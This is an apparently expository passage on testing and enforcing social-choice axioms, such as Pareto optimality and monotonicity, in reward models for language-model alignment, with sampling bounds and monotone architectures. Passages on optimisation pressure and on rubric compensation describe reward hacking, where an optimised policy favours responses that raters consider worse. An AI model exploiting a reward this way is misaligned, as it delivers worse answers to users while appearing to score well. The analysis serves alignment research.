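The table shows percentage scores under impartial culture. Independence requires that a losing alternative not become a winner if every voter still ranks it the same way relative to a winning one. By Arrow's theorem, no rule can score 100 in every column. Stable Voting is a recent rule designed by voting theorists.

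| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | PO | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Word embedding classifier | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 |
| The same, averaged over renamings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

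The averaged network nearly matches Stable Voting, and it is a new rule, since its winners differ from those of each established rule on at least about 9% of profiles. Its exact position is uncertain because a score of 41% from 400 profiles has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and over five repetitions the network averaged 45.9% on independence and came out slightly ahead overall. Further training raised its Condorcet score to 100% but lowered its independence score from 46% to 38.5%.

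*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) uses the axioms to create training labels. For each sampled profile, an exhaustive search finds the committee that violates the fewest axioms, and a network learns to predict that committee. This search is possible only when there are few alternatives.

### A sample without violations

A perfect score on 400 profiles still leaves room for violations. If an axiom fails on a share $q$ of cases, then $n$ independent draws all miss the failures with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

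$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is 0.75% for 400 draws and 0.1% for 3,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million draws. The formula does not depend on the size of the reward model or the number of possible inputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a more general version that also covers samples with violations. For example, three violations in 3,000 draws give a one-sided upper limit of about 0.26%.

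For PO, one draw is a prompt with two responses on which all raters agree. About 21% of MultiPref's pairs qualify, so at that rate a tester would need about 14,000 pairs and 57,000 judgements to get 3,000 draws. For data monotonicity, each draw is a retraining run, so 3,000 draws take about a seventh of the computation of trying every possible added vote on MultiPref.

The sampled comparisons must also be independent of the model. Comparisons that developers used to train or repair the model do not qualify, because it has already been fitted to them. Even a valid bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from.

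### Optimisation seeks out the exceptions

At a violation rate of 0.1%, 10,000 draws contain at least one violation with a probability of 99.995%. Even a rate this low matters because one simple way to optimise against a reward model is to sample many responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose one response in a thousand gets a higher reward than all ordinary responses, although every rater considers it worse. Users see such a response 0.1% of the time if the language model writes a single response, 9.5% of the time if it keeps the highest-reward response of 100, and 63% of the time if it keeps the highest-reward response of 1,000.

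Training against the reward can have the same effect. Suppose the bad responses score only 0.2 points above the ordinary ones. With $\beta=50$, the formula for the optimised policy multiplies their odds by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, which raises their share from 0.1% to about 96%. The 0.1% bound still holds for the starting model, but users now interact with the optimised one.

Mild optimisation preserves part of the guarantee. If all rewards lie within a range of width $R$, optimisation can make a response at most $e^{\beta R}$ times as likely as it was before. With $\beta=1$ and $R=2$, a 0.1% share of bad responses can grow to at most 0.74%. With $\beta=50$, the bound is too large to be useful.

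A tester can also search for violations instead of sampling at random. An and Du describe how this can go wrong in auctions run by neural networks. Designers want bidders to have no reason to lie, so during training they search for profitable false bids and penalise the network for any they find. The search can get stuck and underestimate how much a bidder could gain by lying. Some auctions that looked safe in training then failed against stronger attacks. A search that finds no violations also gives no bound on the violation rate, unlike a random sample that contains none.

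### Aggregating a sample of opinions

The training data for a reward model are also a sample of both people and questions. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) asks what an aggregation rule can guarantee when it is based on only such a sample and the number of questions, or "issues", may be infinite. In alignment, an issue can be a prompt with two responses, and a person's opinion is their choice between the two.

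The sample $S$ consists of pairs $(i_k,o_k)$. Each issue $i_k$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal D$ that reflects how important the issues are, and $o_k$ is a random person's opinion on it. From these pairs, the rule must choose a candidate $C$, which takes a side on every issue. The candidate space $\mathcal C$ contains the available options, which for a reward model are all the patterns of preferences that its parameters can produce. Let $M_i(C(i))$ be the share of the population that agrees with $C$ on issue $i$. Qiu's generalisation bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

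$$\Bigl|\frac1{|S|}\sum_k\mathbf 1[C(i_k)=o_k]-\mathbb E_{i\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[M_i(C(i))\bigr]\Bigr|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all }C\in\mathcal C,$$

provided that

$$|S|\ge\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,V\Bigl(\log V+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log\frac1\delta\Bigr).$$

The sum divided by $|S|$ is the share of sampled opinions that $C$ matches, and the expectation is $C$'s average agreement with the whole population. The theorem guarantees that the two differ by at most $\epsilon$, except with probability at most $\delta$. $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of issues on which the candidates can take every possible combination of sides. For a linear reward model, $V$ is at most the number of features. The constant $c$ is unspecified, but with $c=1$, $V=2{,}048$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the bound requires about 11 million comparisons, while HH has 169,352.

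The required sample size is so much larger than 3,000 because the bound holds for all candidate models at once, including one that the rule selects to fit the sample. The estimate $3/n$ is valid only for a model chosen before the sample is drawn.

The candidate that matches the most sampled opinions therefore comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible agreement with the population. Its agreement may be up to $\epsilon$ lower in the population than in the sample, and the best candidate's may be up to $\epsilon$ higher. This does not directly cover reward models, because they minimise the Bradley–Terry loss instead of the number of mismatches. High average agreement also does not guarantee PO. If everyone agrees on 2% of issues, a candidate within two percentage points of the optimum could get all of those issues wrong.

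Qiu therefore formulates a separate Pareto axiom. It applies when two candidates differ on a single issue and the whole population takes the same side on it. The rule must then avoid the candidate on the opposite side, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Choosing the candidate with the most matches satisfies this axiom, but Bradley–Terry fitting of linear rewards does not. In the four-response example, the majority's ranking $a,b,c',c$ and the fitted ranking $a,b,c,c'$ are both candidates and differ only on the unanimous pair. If raters compare all six pairs equally often, the fit produces the wrong ranking once the sample is large enough.

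The axiom can become vacuous when there are infinitely many issues. If the feature differences between responses are dense in the embedding space, two linear rewards that disagree about one pair also disagree about infinitely many others. No two candidates then differ on exactly one issue, so the axiom never applies.

Qiu's impossibility theorems apply when people rank at least three outcomes for each issue. They show that no rule can satisfy the Pareto axiom, the independence condition from Arrow's theorem, and convergence if every combination of rankings is a candidate. Convergence requires the rule to settle on one order of two outcomes as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split over that order. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, each with its own ranking, so that no pair of outcomes is tied. With a large sample, the rule settles on a ranking,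 and Arrow's theorem implies that one block always decides that ranking. But the sample does not show which block an opinion came from, so no block can have that power.

A second theorem covers restricted candidate spaces. The order "$u$ above $v$" is privileged if swapping $u$ and $v$ in any candidate that ranks $v$ above $u$ always gives another candidate. The impossibility also holds here if, on some issue, the privileged orders form a cycle through three or more outcomes. Such a cycle exists when three responses can be scored freely, because every ranking of them is then possible. A linear reward on three responses with a single feature, valued 0, 1 and 2, can produce only two rankings, which differ by a swap of the outer responses. The privileged orders then form no cycle of three, and a majority vote between the outer responses satisfies all three axioms.

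These theorems rule out PO only in combination with independence, which Borda and Bradley–Terry fitting with free scores both violate. They are therefore not an argument against requiring PO of a reward model.

### Exact probabilities from the tree of responses

A language model assigns an exact probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response. Finding one bad response with probability $10^{-7}$ therefore proves that the total probability of a bad response is at least $10^{-7}$. Random sampling would need millions of draws to find that response.

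Nazeri and colleagues use this to search the tree of possible continuations, guided by a direction in the network's activations that separates harmful from harmless responses. The search gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. This bound is valid even if the guide is poor, because each harmful response found contributes its exact probability. They tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with responses of up to 128 tokens. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, while the search nearly always found some. Its lower bounds ranged from about $10^{-34}$ to $10^{-6}$. The smallest of these have no practical importance.

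A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the search has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and bad ones with 0.1, and has not explored the remaining 0.3. The probability of a bad response then lies between 10% and 40%. If further search splits the 0.3 into 0.2 acceptable, 0.06 bad and 0.04 unexplored, the range shrinks to 16–20%. The method always expands the most probable unexplored branch, and the paper proves that no other order settles all branches above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

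They applied it to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. On the tasks with the longer limit, checking a prompt took about two minutes and up to 2,500 runs of the model. They call a prompt safe if the response is acceptable with at least 90% probability, and risky otherwise. In a test of insecure code with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 155 of 300 prompts were risky, 25 were safe and 120 were undecided. Because the prompts were a random sample, a Clopper–Pearson interval gives 95% confidence that at least 46% of all prompts in that distribution are risky for this model.

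Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain from a language model's likely continuations. At each step, they keep the most probable tokens until these cover a share $\alpha$ of the probability, up to a maximum of $k$ tokens, and send the rest to a single end state. A standard model checker can then compute the probability that the text ever acquires some property.

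For Mistral-7B, with $\alpha=0.8$, $k=15$ and five tokens, the chain had about 260,000 states and took over six hours to build and seven to check. After "The player won because", the text had a 3.65% probability of leaning towards male terms and a 0.3% probability of leaning towards female terms. These figures are exact for the restricted process but only lower bounds for the model. If each step keeps just 80% of the probability, 67% has gone to end states after five tokens.

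### Replacing harmfulness with an axiom

A reward model doesn't generate text, so these methods also need a language model. To test PO, we fix a prompt and a reference response $y_0$, and say that a response $y$ violates PO relative to $y_0$ if every rater prefers $y_0$ but the reward model gives $y$ the higher reward. The search then bounds the probability that the language model generates such a response. To compare two generated responses, one could treat them as a single text of twice the length.

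Wadhwa and colleagues' method requires a deterministic check of each response, so the raters would have to be language models with fixed verdicts. The workload is manageable if the search ignores responses with a probability below 0.001. Fewer than 1,000 complete responses per prompt then need a verdict, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

To find PO violations, Nazeri and colleagues' search would have to be changed to count only complete responses. It counts a whole branch at once because it assumes that a harmful beginning remains harmful however the text continues. But a later sentence can remove a PO violation, because it may change both the reward and the raters' preferences.

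Response length is the main obstacle. If the model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.8, a particular 32-token response has a probability of 0.0008, and a 100-token response about $2\times10^{-10}$. A search that stops at a probability of 0.001 would leave such responses undecided. For now, these methods suit short answers and prompts for which each word of the response is nearly certain. Within those limits, a tester can apply them directly to the optimised policy, where violations are most likely to concentrate.

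## Building the axiom into the reward model

Developers can choose a training method or an architecture that rules out violations of an axiom, instead of searching a finished reward model for them. As noted earlier, free Bradley–Terry scores satisfy data monotonicity, and training on uniform comparison directions satisfies PO under the idealised conditions that Hollender and Kraiczy describe. Other methods impose PO and PMC on a linear reward model as explicit constraints, or make a network monotone by restricting its weights.

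### Filling the ranking from the top

Leximax Copeland subject to PO, the linear rule that Ge and colleagues designed to satisfy both PO and PMC, starts from each response's Copeland score (its number of majority wins) and fills the ranking one position at a time:

1. List the responses that have no position yet, from the highest Copeland score to the lowest.
2. Test whether some $\theta$ puts the first response on the list into the next position, keeps all earlier placements and respects every unanimous pair.
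3. If such a $\theta$ exists, fix the placement. Otherwise, test the next response on the list.

Each test is a linear program that looks for a $\theta$ with $\langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle\ge1$ for every pair in which $a$ must rank above $b$. Requiring a margin of 1 excludes no ranking, because multiplying $\theta$ by a large enough number raises every positive margin to at least 1.

The nine-response example shows why the theorem about majority-based rules does not apply to this rule. In the example, $c^*$ wins all eight of its majority contests, but no linear reward can rank it first. $c_1^+$ and $c_2^+$ come next, with six wins each. In the profile where nobody ranks $c_1^+$ first, everyone prefers $c^*$ to $c_1^+$, so $c_1^+$ fails the test and $c_2^+$ passes. In the profile where nobody ranks $c_2^+$ first, $c_1^+$ wins. The majority results are the same in both profiles, but the rule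 picks different winners because it also uses unanimous preferences, which differ between the profiles.

PO holds because every test enforces it. If a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, each response passes its test at the first attempt, so PMC holds too. The rule also satisfies winner monotonicity and majority consistency, which means that if more than half of the raters rank a response first, it comes out first. The rule violates separability because two groups of raters can each produce the same ranking with $a$ on top, while the merged group puts $b$ on top.

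For $m$ responses, the rule solves at most $m(m+1)/2$ linear programs, so it runs in polynomial time even though there are $m!$ possible rankings. Linear rewards with $d$ parameters can produce at most $m^{O(d)}$ of these rankings. For each pair of responses, the parameter vectors that give both the same reward form a hyperplane. The hyperplanes for all pairs divide the parameter space into at most $m^{O(d)}$ regions, each with a single ranking.

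The rule assumes that every rater's own ranking is among those available, which guarantees that at least one available ranking respects all the unanimous pairs. Without this assumption, the tests for first place can all fail, and the rule returns nothing. Checking the assumption requires complete rankings, which preference datasets do not contain. The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority winners, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples. But pairs that look unanimous because only four raters judged them may contradict each other, and then no $\theta$ satisfies them all.

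Another problem is that the rule determines the order of the responses but not the distances between their rewards, and the optimised policy depends on those distances. In the four-response example, the rule returns the majority's ranking $a,b,c',c$. One valid $\theta$ is $(1,1)$, with rewards of 3, 2, 0.002 and 0. Another is $(1,\,100.8)$, with rewards of 102.8, 101.8, 1 and 0. Both satisfy PO and PMC, but they lead to very different language models.

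### Slack for responses that do not fit

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed a method that always returns a reward. It gives each response its own correction $\varepsilon_a$, called slack, so that $r(a)=\langle\theta,x_a\rangle+\varepsilon_a$. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack with which the rewards satisfy the axioms:

$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\ \sum_a|\varepsilon_a|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle+\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_b\ge\eta\ \ \text{for all }(a,b)\in P,\qquad -1\le\theta_j\le1 .$$

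The preferred response's reward must exceed the other's by at least the margin $\eta>0$, and the limits on $\theta$ fix the scale of the rewards. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, $P$ consists of all majority pairs, including the unanimous ones.

If the majority pairs form a cycle, the method must drop some of them. It sorts the responses by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drops every pair that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous pair, because if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then any response that beats $a$ also beats $b$, and $b$ also loses to $a$, so $a$ has fewer losses. A response that beats all the others has no losses and keeps all its constraints, so it receives the highest reward.

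Suppose three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the single feature values 0, 1 and 2, and every rater ranks them $b,c,a$. No linear reward produces this ranking. With $\eta=0.01$, the program sets $\theta=0.005$ and gives $b$ a slack of 0.015, so the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 0.02 and 0.01. If the language model then writes a near-copy of $b$ with the feature value 1.1, that response has no slack, so its reward is 0.0055, below that of $c$. The guarantee covers only the listed responses, but the language model will mostly write responses that are not on the list.

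The total slack is never more than $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, because the program could always set $\theta=0$ and space the rewards $\eta$ apart. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need at least half that much. In these cases all raters agree, but the feature vectors lie so close together that no permitted $\theta$ can separate them. They note that the total stays below a constant if $\eta$ is at most about $1/m^2$. This mostly reflects the choice of unit, since a smaller margin needs smaller corrections. A small total alone therefore does not show that the preferences are nearly linear.

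Positive slack also does not prove that a linear reward is impossible. In the four-response example, a permitted linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, but with a lead of at most 0.0099 on the closest pair. The slack is therefore zero at $\eta=0.001$ but positive at $\eta=0.1$. A set of non-negative weights on the pairs in $P$, not all zero, does prove impossibility if the weighted feature differences sum to zero. In the one-feature example, a weight of 2 on $(b,c)$ and 1 on $(c,a)$ gives $2(1-2)+1(2-0)=0$.

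### Penalising the errors of the linear part

Since only $\theta$ can score new text, its errors matter more than the slack, and minimising the slack does not minimise them. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one rater and four responses in which the program's $\theta$ reverses four of the six pairs, while a $\theta$ with the opposite sign reverses only two. Their second program therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part does not separate by the margin:

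$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\ \sum_a|\varepsilon_a|+\lambda\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\max\bigl(0,\ \eta-\langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle\bigr),$$

under the same constraints. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the errors of $\theta$ and allows more slack. Counting the reversed pairs exactly would require a 0/1 variable for each pair, which makes the problem much harder, so the program penalises the size of each shortfall instead. With $\lambda=30$, it finds the better sign in the example.

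The penalty is a hinge loss on majority choices. The constraints depend only on which response wins each majority contest, so the impossibility theorem for majority-based rules applies to $\theta$. The rewards with slack always satisfy PO, but $\theta$, the part developers can deploy, must violate it on some profiles.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the programs on data that Google DeepMind collected for its Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written. The main experiment used 500 elections at a time, with 2,000 statements that each had 768 features. The table shows the percentage of pairs in $P$ that $\theta$ reversed, for the second program and for Bradley–Terry fitting. The researchers obtained the smaller feature sets by compressing the 768 features.

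| Features | All pairs, second program | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, second program | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |

The main result is a 16.12% reduction in violations, measured in percentage points (from 17.51% to 1.39%). The researchers counted violations on the same pairs they used to fit $\theta$, so the result doesn't show how $\theta$ ranks new statements. Three comparisons between neighbours determine a ranking of four statements, so $\theta$ had to satisfy about 1,500 comparisons with 768 adjustable numbers. Much of the reduction may therefore be due to memorisation, and the sharp rise in violations with 500 features also suggests this.

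The comparison also favours the new method because Bradley–Terry fitting uses individual votes and is not designed to reproduce majority choices, which make up most of $P$. Its optimiser also stopped after at most 100 iterations, possibly before reaching the minimum. Even so, Bradley–Terry fitting reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the second program at 500 features and below. This is probably because the program penalises errors on 3–2 and 5–0 majorities equally, while the Bradley–Terry loss gives unanimous pairs far more influence.

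The speed is encouraging. The second program took 12 minutes and Bradley–Terry fitting took about 50, whereas leximax Copeland could need two million linear programs for the same number of responses. The total slack of the first program was 0.0021, about a tenth of the 0.02 that would suffice with $\theta=0$, so the linear part removed most of the need for slack on these pairs.

### Networks that cannot decrease

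Input monotonicity is easier to build in, and the guarantee then covers every possible input. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function such as ReLU. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any output of the layer, or of a stack of such layers. To keep the weights non-negative, developers can let them take any value during training and use their absolute values in the computation, as *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) does.

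With ReLU, this restriction excludes many useful rewards because the network can only compute convex functions. Suppose two judges give one answer the scores $(10,0)$ and another $(0,10)$, and both answers receive the same reward. Convexity then prevents a balanced answer with scores $(5,5)$ from receiving a higher reward than these two. The network also cannot compute $\min(u,2)$, which stops increasing once a judge's score $u$ reaches 2.

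One remedy is to alternate ReLU with its mirror image, $\min(0,s)$. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers that alternate between the two can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points. Another remedy is to use only ReLU and make all the weights zero or negative, which gives the same flexibility with four layers. For example, $\min(u,2)=2-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-u)$ has two negative weights, and it is still non-decreasing in $u$ because the second weight undoes the first one's reversal of direction.

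Min-max networks get the same guarantee from a different structure. They compute several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, take the maximum within each group, and then take the minimum over the groups. Neither operation can turn increasing functions into a decreasing one. To see why this structure is flexible enough, let $f$ be a non-decreasing function that rises by at most $K$ when every input rises by 1. For each point $p$, define

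$$g_p(x)=\max\Bigl(f(p),\ \max_i\bigl[f(p)+K(x_i-p_i)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The function $g_p$ is never below $f$, and it equals $f$ at $p$. The minimum of $g_p$ over all points $p$ is therefore exactly $f$, and the minimum over a fine grid of points closely approximates it. However, ten judges with ten grid values each would require $10^{10}$ groups, so the theorem does not guarantee a small network.

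In practice, monotone networks can work with thousands of inputs. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) combine both ideas in Max-Monotone Networks, which they use to prove that physical systems stay out of unsafe states. The network computes a number that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe state, and the proof shows that this number cannot go from low to high as the system moves. A monotone function is largest at the upper corner of a box and smallest at the lower corner, so checking a few corners can cover infinitely many states. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 dimensions in 13 minutes, using 13,666 queries to a simulator. Two competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

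That result also requires the physical system to be monotone, and every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe. These conditions have no direct counterpart in a reward model, but a monotone reward network can still replace bound propagation with evaluations at two corners of the input range. If a judge's scores vary by up to half a point between runs, evaluating the network once with all scores lowered by half a point and once with all scores raised by half a point gives the full range of possible rewards.

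Fingerhut and colleagues extend this trick to functions that rise in some places and fall in others by subtracting one monotone network from another. The difference is not monotone, so it does not satisfy the Pareto-type property, but bounding its output still takes only two evaluations. For networks with eight layers, the bounds were about 5% wider than those of α-CROWN, the bound-tuning method behind the competition's winning tool, but computing them took about one twenty-thousandth of the time.

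### Rewards that combine criterion scores

Developers already train language models with rewards to which these designs apply. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula,

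$$R=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the clip replaces values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. Meeting a desirable criterion can never lower this reward, and committing a fault can never raise it. The signs of the weights prove this, so nobody needs a solver. The clip can create ties, though, because it gives a bad response and an even worse one the same reward of 0.

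*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests an alternative in which one language model reads the whole rubric and returns a single number. This avoids choosing weights by hand, but leaves no explicit formula for combining the criteria. Proving monotonicity therefore requires verifying the language model itself, which no current tool can do.

Researchers have also proposed more flexible ways to combine scores than adding them. *UC-MOA* (2025) uses strictly increasing neural networks to turn several reward scores into one, with a different network for each way of valuing the objectives. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each verdict as evidence about a hidden quality, much as an exam question provides evidence of ability, and assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. The resulting language model scored 1.7 points higher on the criteria than one trained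 with a standard method. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the scores monotonically for dependencies between criteria, then adds them with positive and negative weights. Together, these two steps do not guarantee a monotone reward, because the reward could fall if a higher score on a desirable criterion also raised the estimated probability of a fault.

In all these designs, the guarantee again covers only how the scores are combined, not whether they are accurate. If a judge gives a false answer a higher truthfulness score than a correct one, a monotone combination carries that error into the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes another weakness in a common variant that replaces each yes/no verdict with the judge's probability of "yes". Confident judgements give probabilities near 0 or 1, so the variant behaves much like the yes/no version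 and separates few responses.

Monotonicity also does not determine how criteria trade off against each other. Suppose a critical criterion has weight 3 and four minor ones have weight 1 each. A response that meets only the minor criteria scores $4/7\approx0.57$, and one that meets only the critical criterion scores $3/7\approx0.43$. PO does not apply here because the criteria disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this kind of compensation for a failed critical criterion as a form of reward hacking. A reward equal to the smaller of the critical score and the average minor score would prevent it and still be monotone.

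If the criterion scores are linear in a fixed embedding, a weighted sum with non-negative weights also passes the cone test for PO over all directions. A developer who knows each criterion's direction in the embedding can fit one weight per criterion instead of 2,048 parameters. This guarantee covers new text, unlike the one from the slack programs.

### The cost in accuracy

A restricted model may fit the data less well. Liu and colleagues compared several monotone designs with their own approach, which trains an ordinary network until a solver certifies it. One of the designs, the deep lattice network, interpolates between learned values on a grid. The first three rows show the percentage of correct predictions, and the last shows an error, for which lower is better.

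| Task | Non-negative weights | Min-max | Deep lattice | Trained until certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 67.3 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| Loan default | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Chest disease from X-rays | 64.7 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Comments on blog posts (error) | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.158 |

The built-in designs trail the certified model by at most two percentage points, and on loan defaults by almost nothing. Part of the certified model's lead on X-rays came from also training the network that extracts features from the images. With that network frozen, the certified model's accuracy fell to 62.3%, below all the others. The comparison does not include an unrestricted network, so it shows how accurate the routes to monotonicity are relative to each other, but not how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity. The built-in designs tested also predate the alternating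 and non-positive ones that Sartor and colleagues analyse.

Fingerhut and colleagues compared their networks with unrestricted ones. The share of variation explained fell by at most 0.011, for example from 0.994 to 0.988 on a swinging pendulum. But subtracting one monotone network from another restores much of the flexibility each lacks, so the drop could be larger for a single monotone network.

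Enforcing PO on a linear reward model may raise the minimum loss only slightly. Ge and colleagues treat "subject to PO" as an add-on to other rules. Adding it to the Bradley–Terry loss introduces one linear constraint for each unanimous pair and leaves the problem convex. In the four-response example, the constraint on $c'$ and $c$ raises the minimum loss by only about 0.0001. The increase will be larger when the features make it hard to satisfy many unanimous pairs at once.

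A monotone network's lower accuracy is not always a defect. If people's overall ratings fall as a judge's score for detail rises, an unrestricted network will learn this pattern and violate monotonicity, while a monotone network will fit the ratings less well. The developer then has to decide whether the raters were inconsistent or whether more detail is worse beyond some point.
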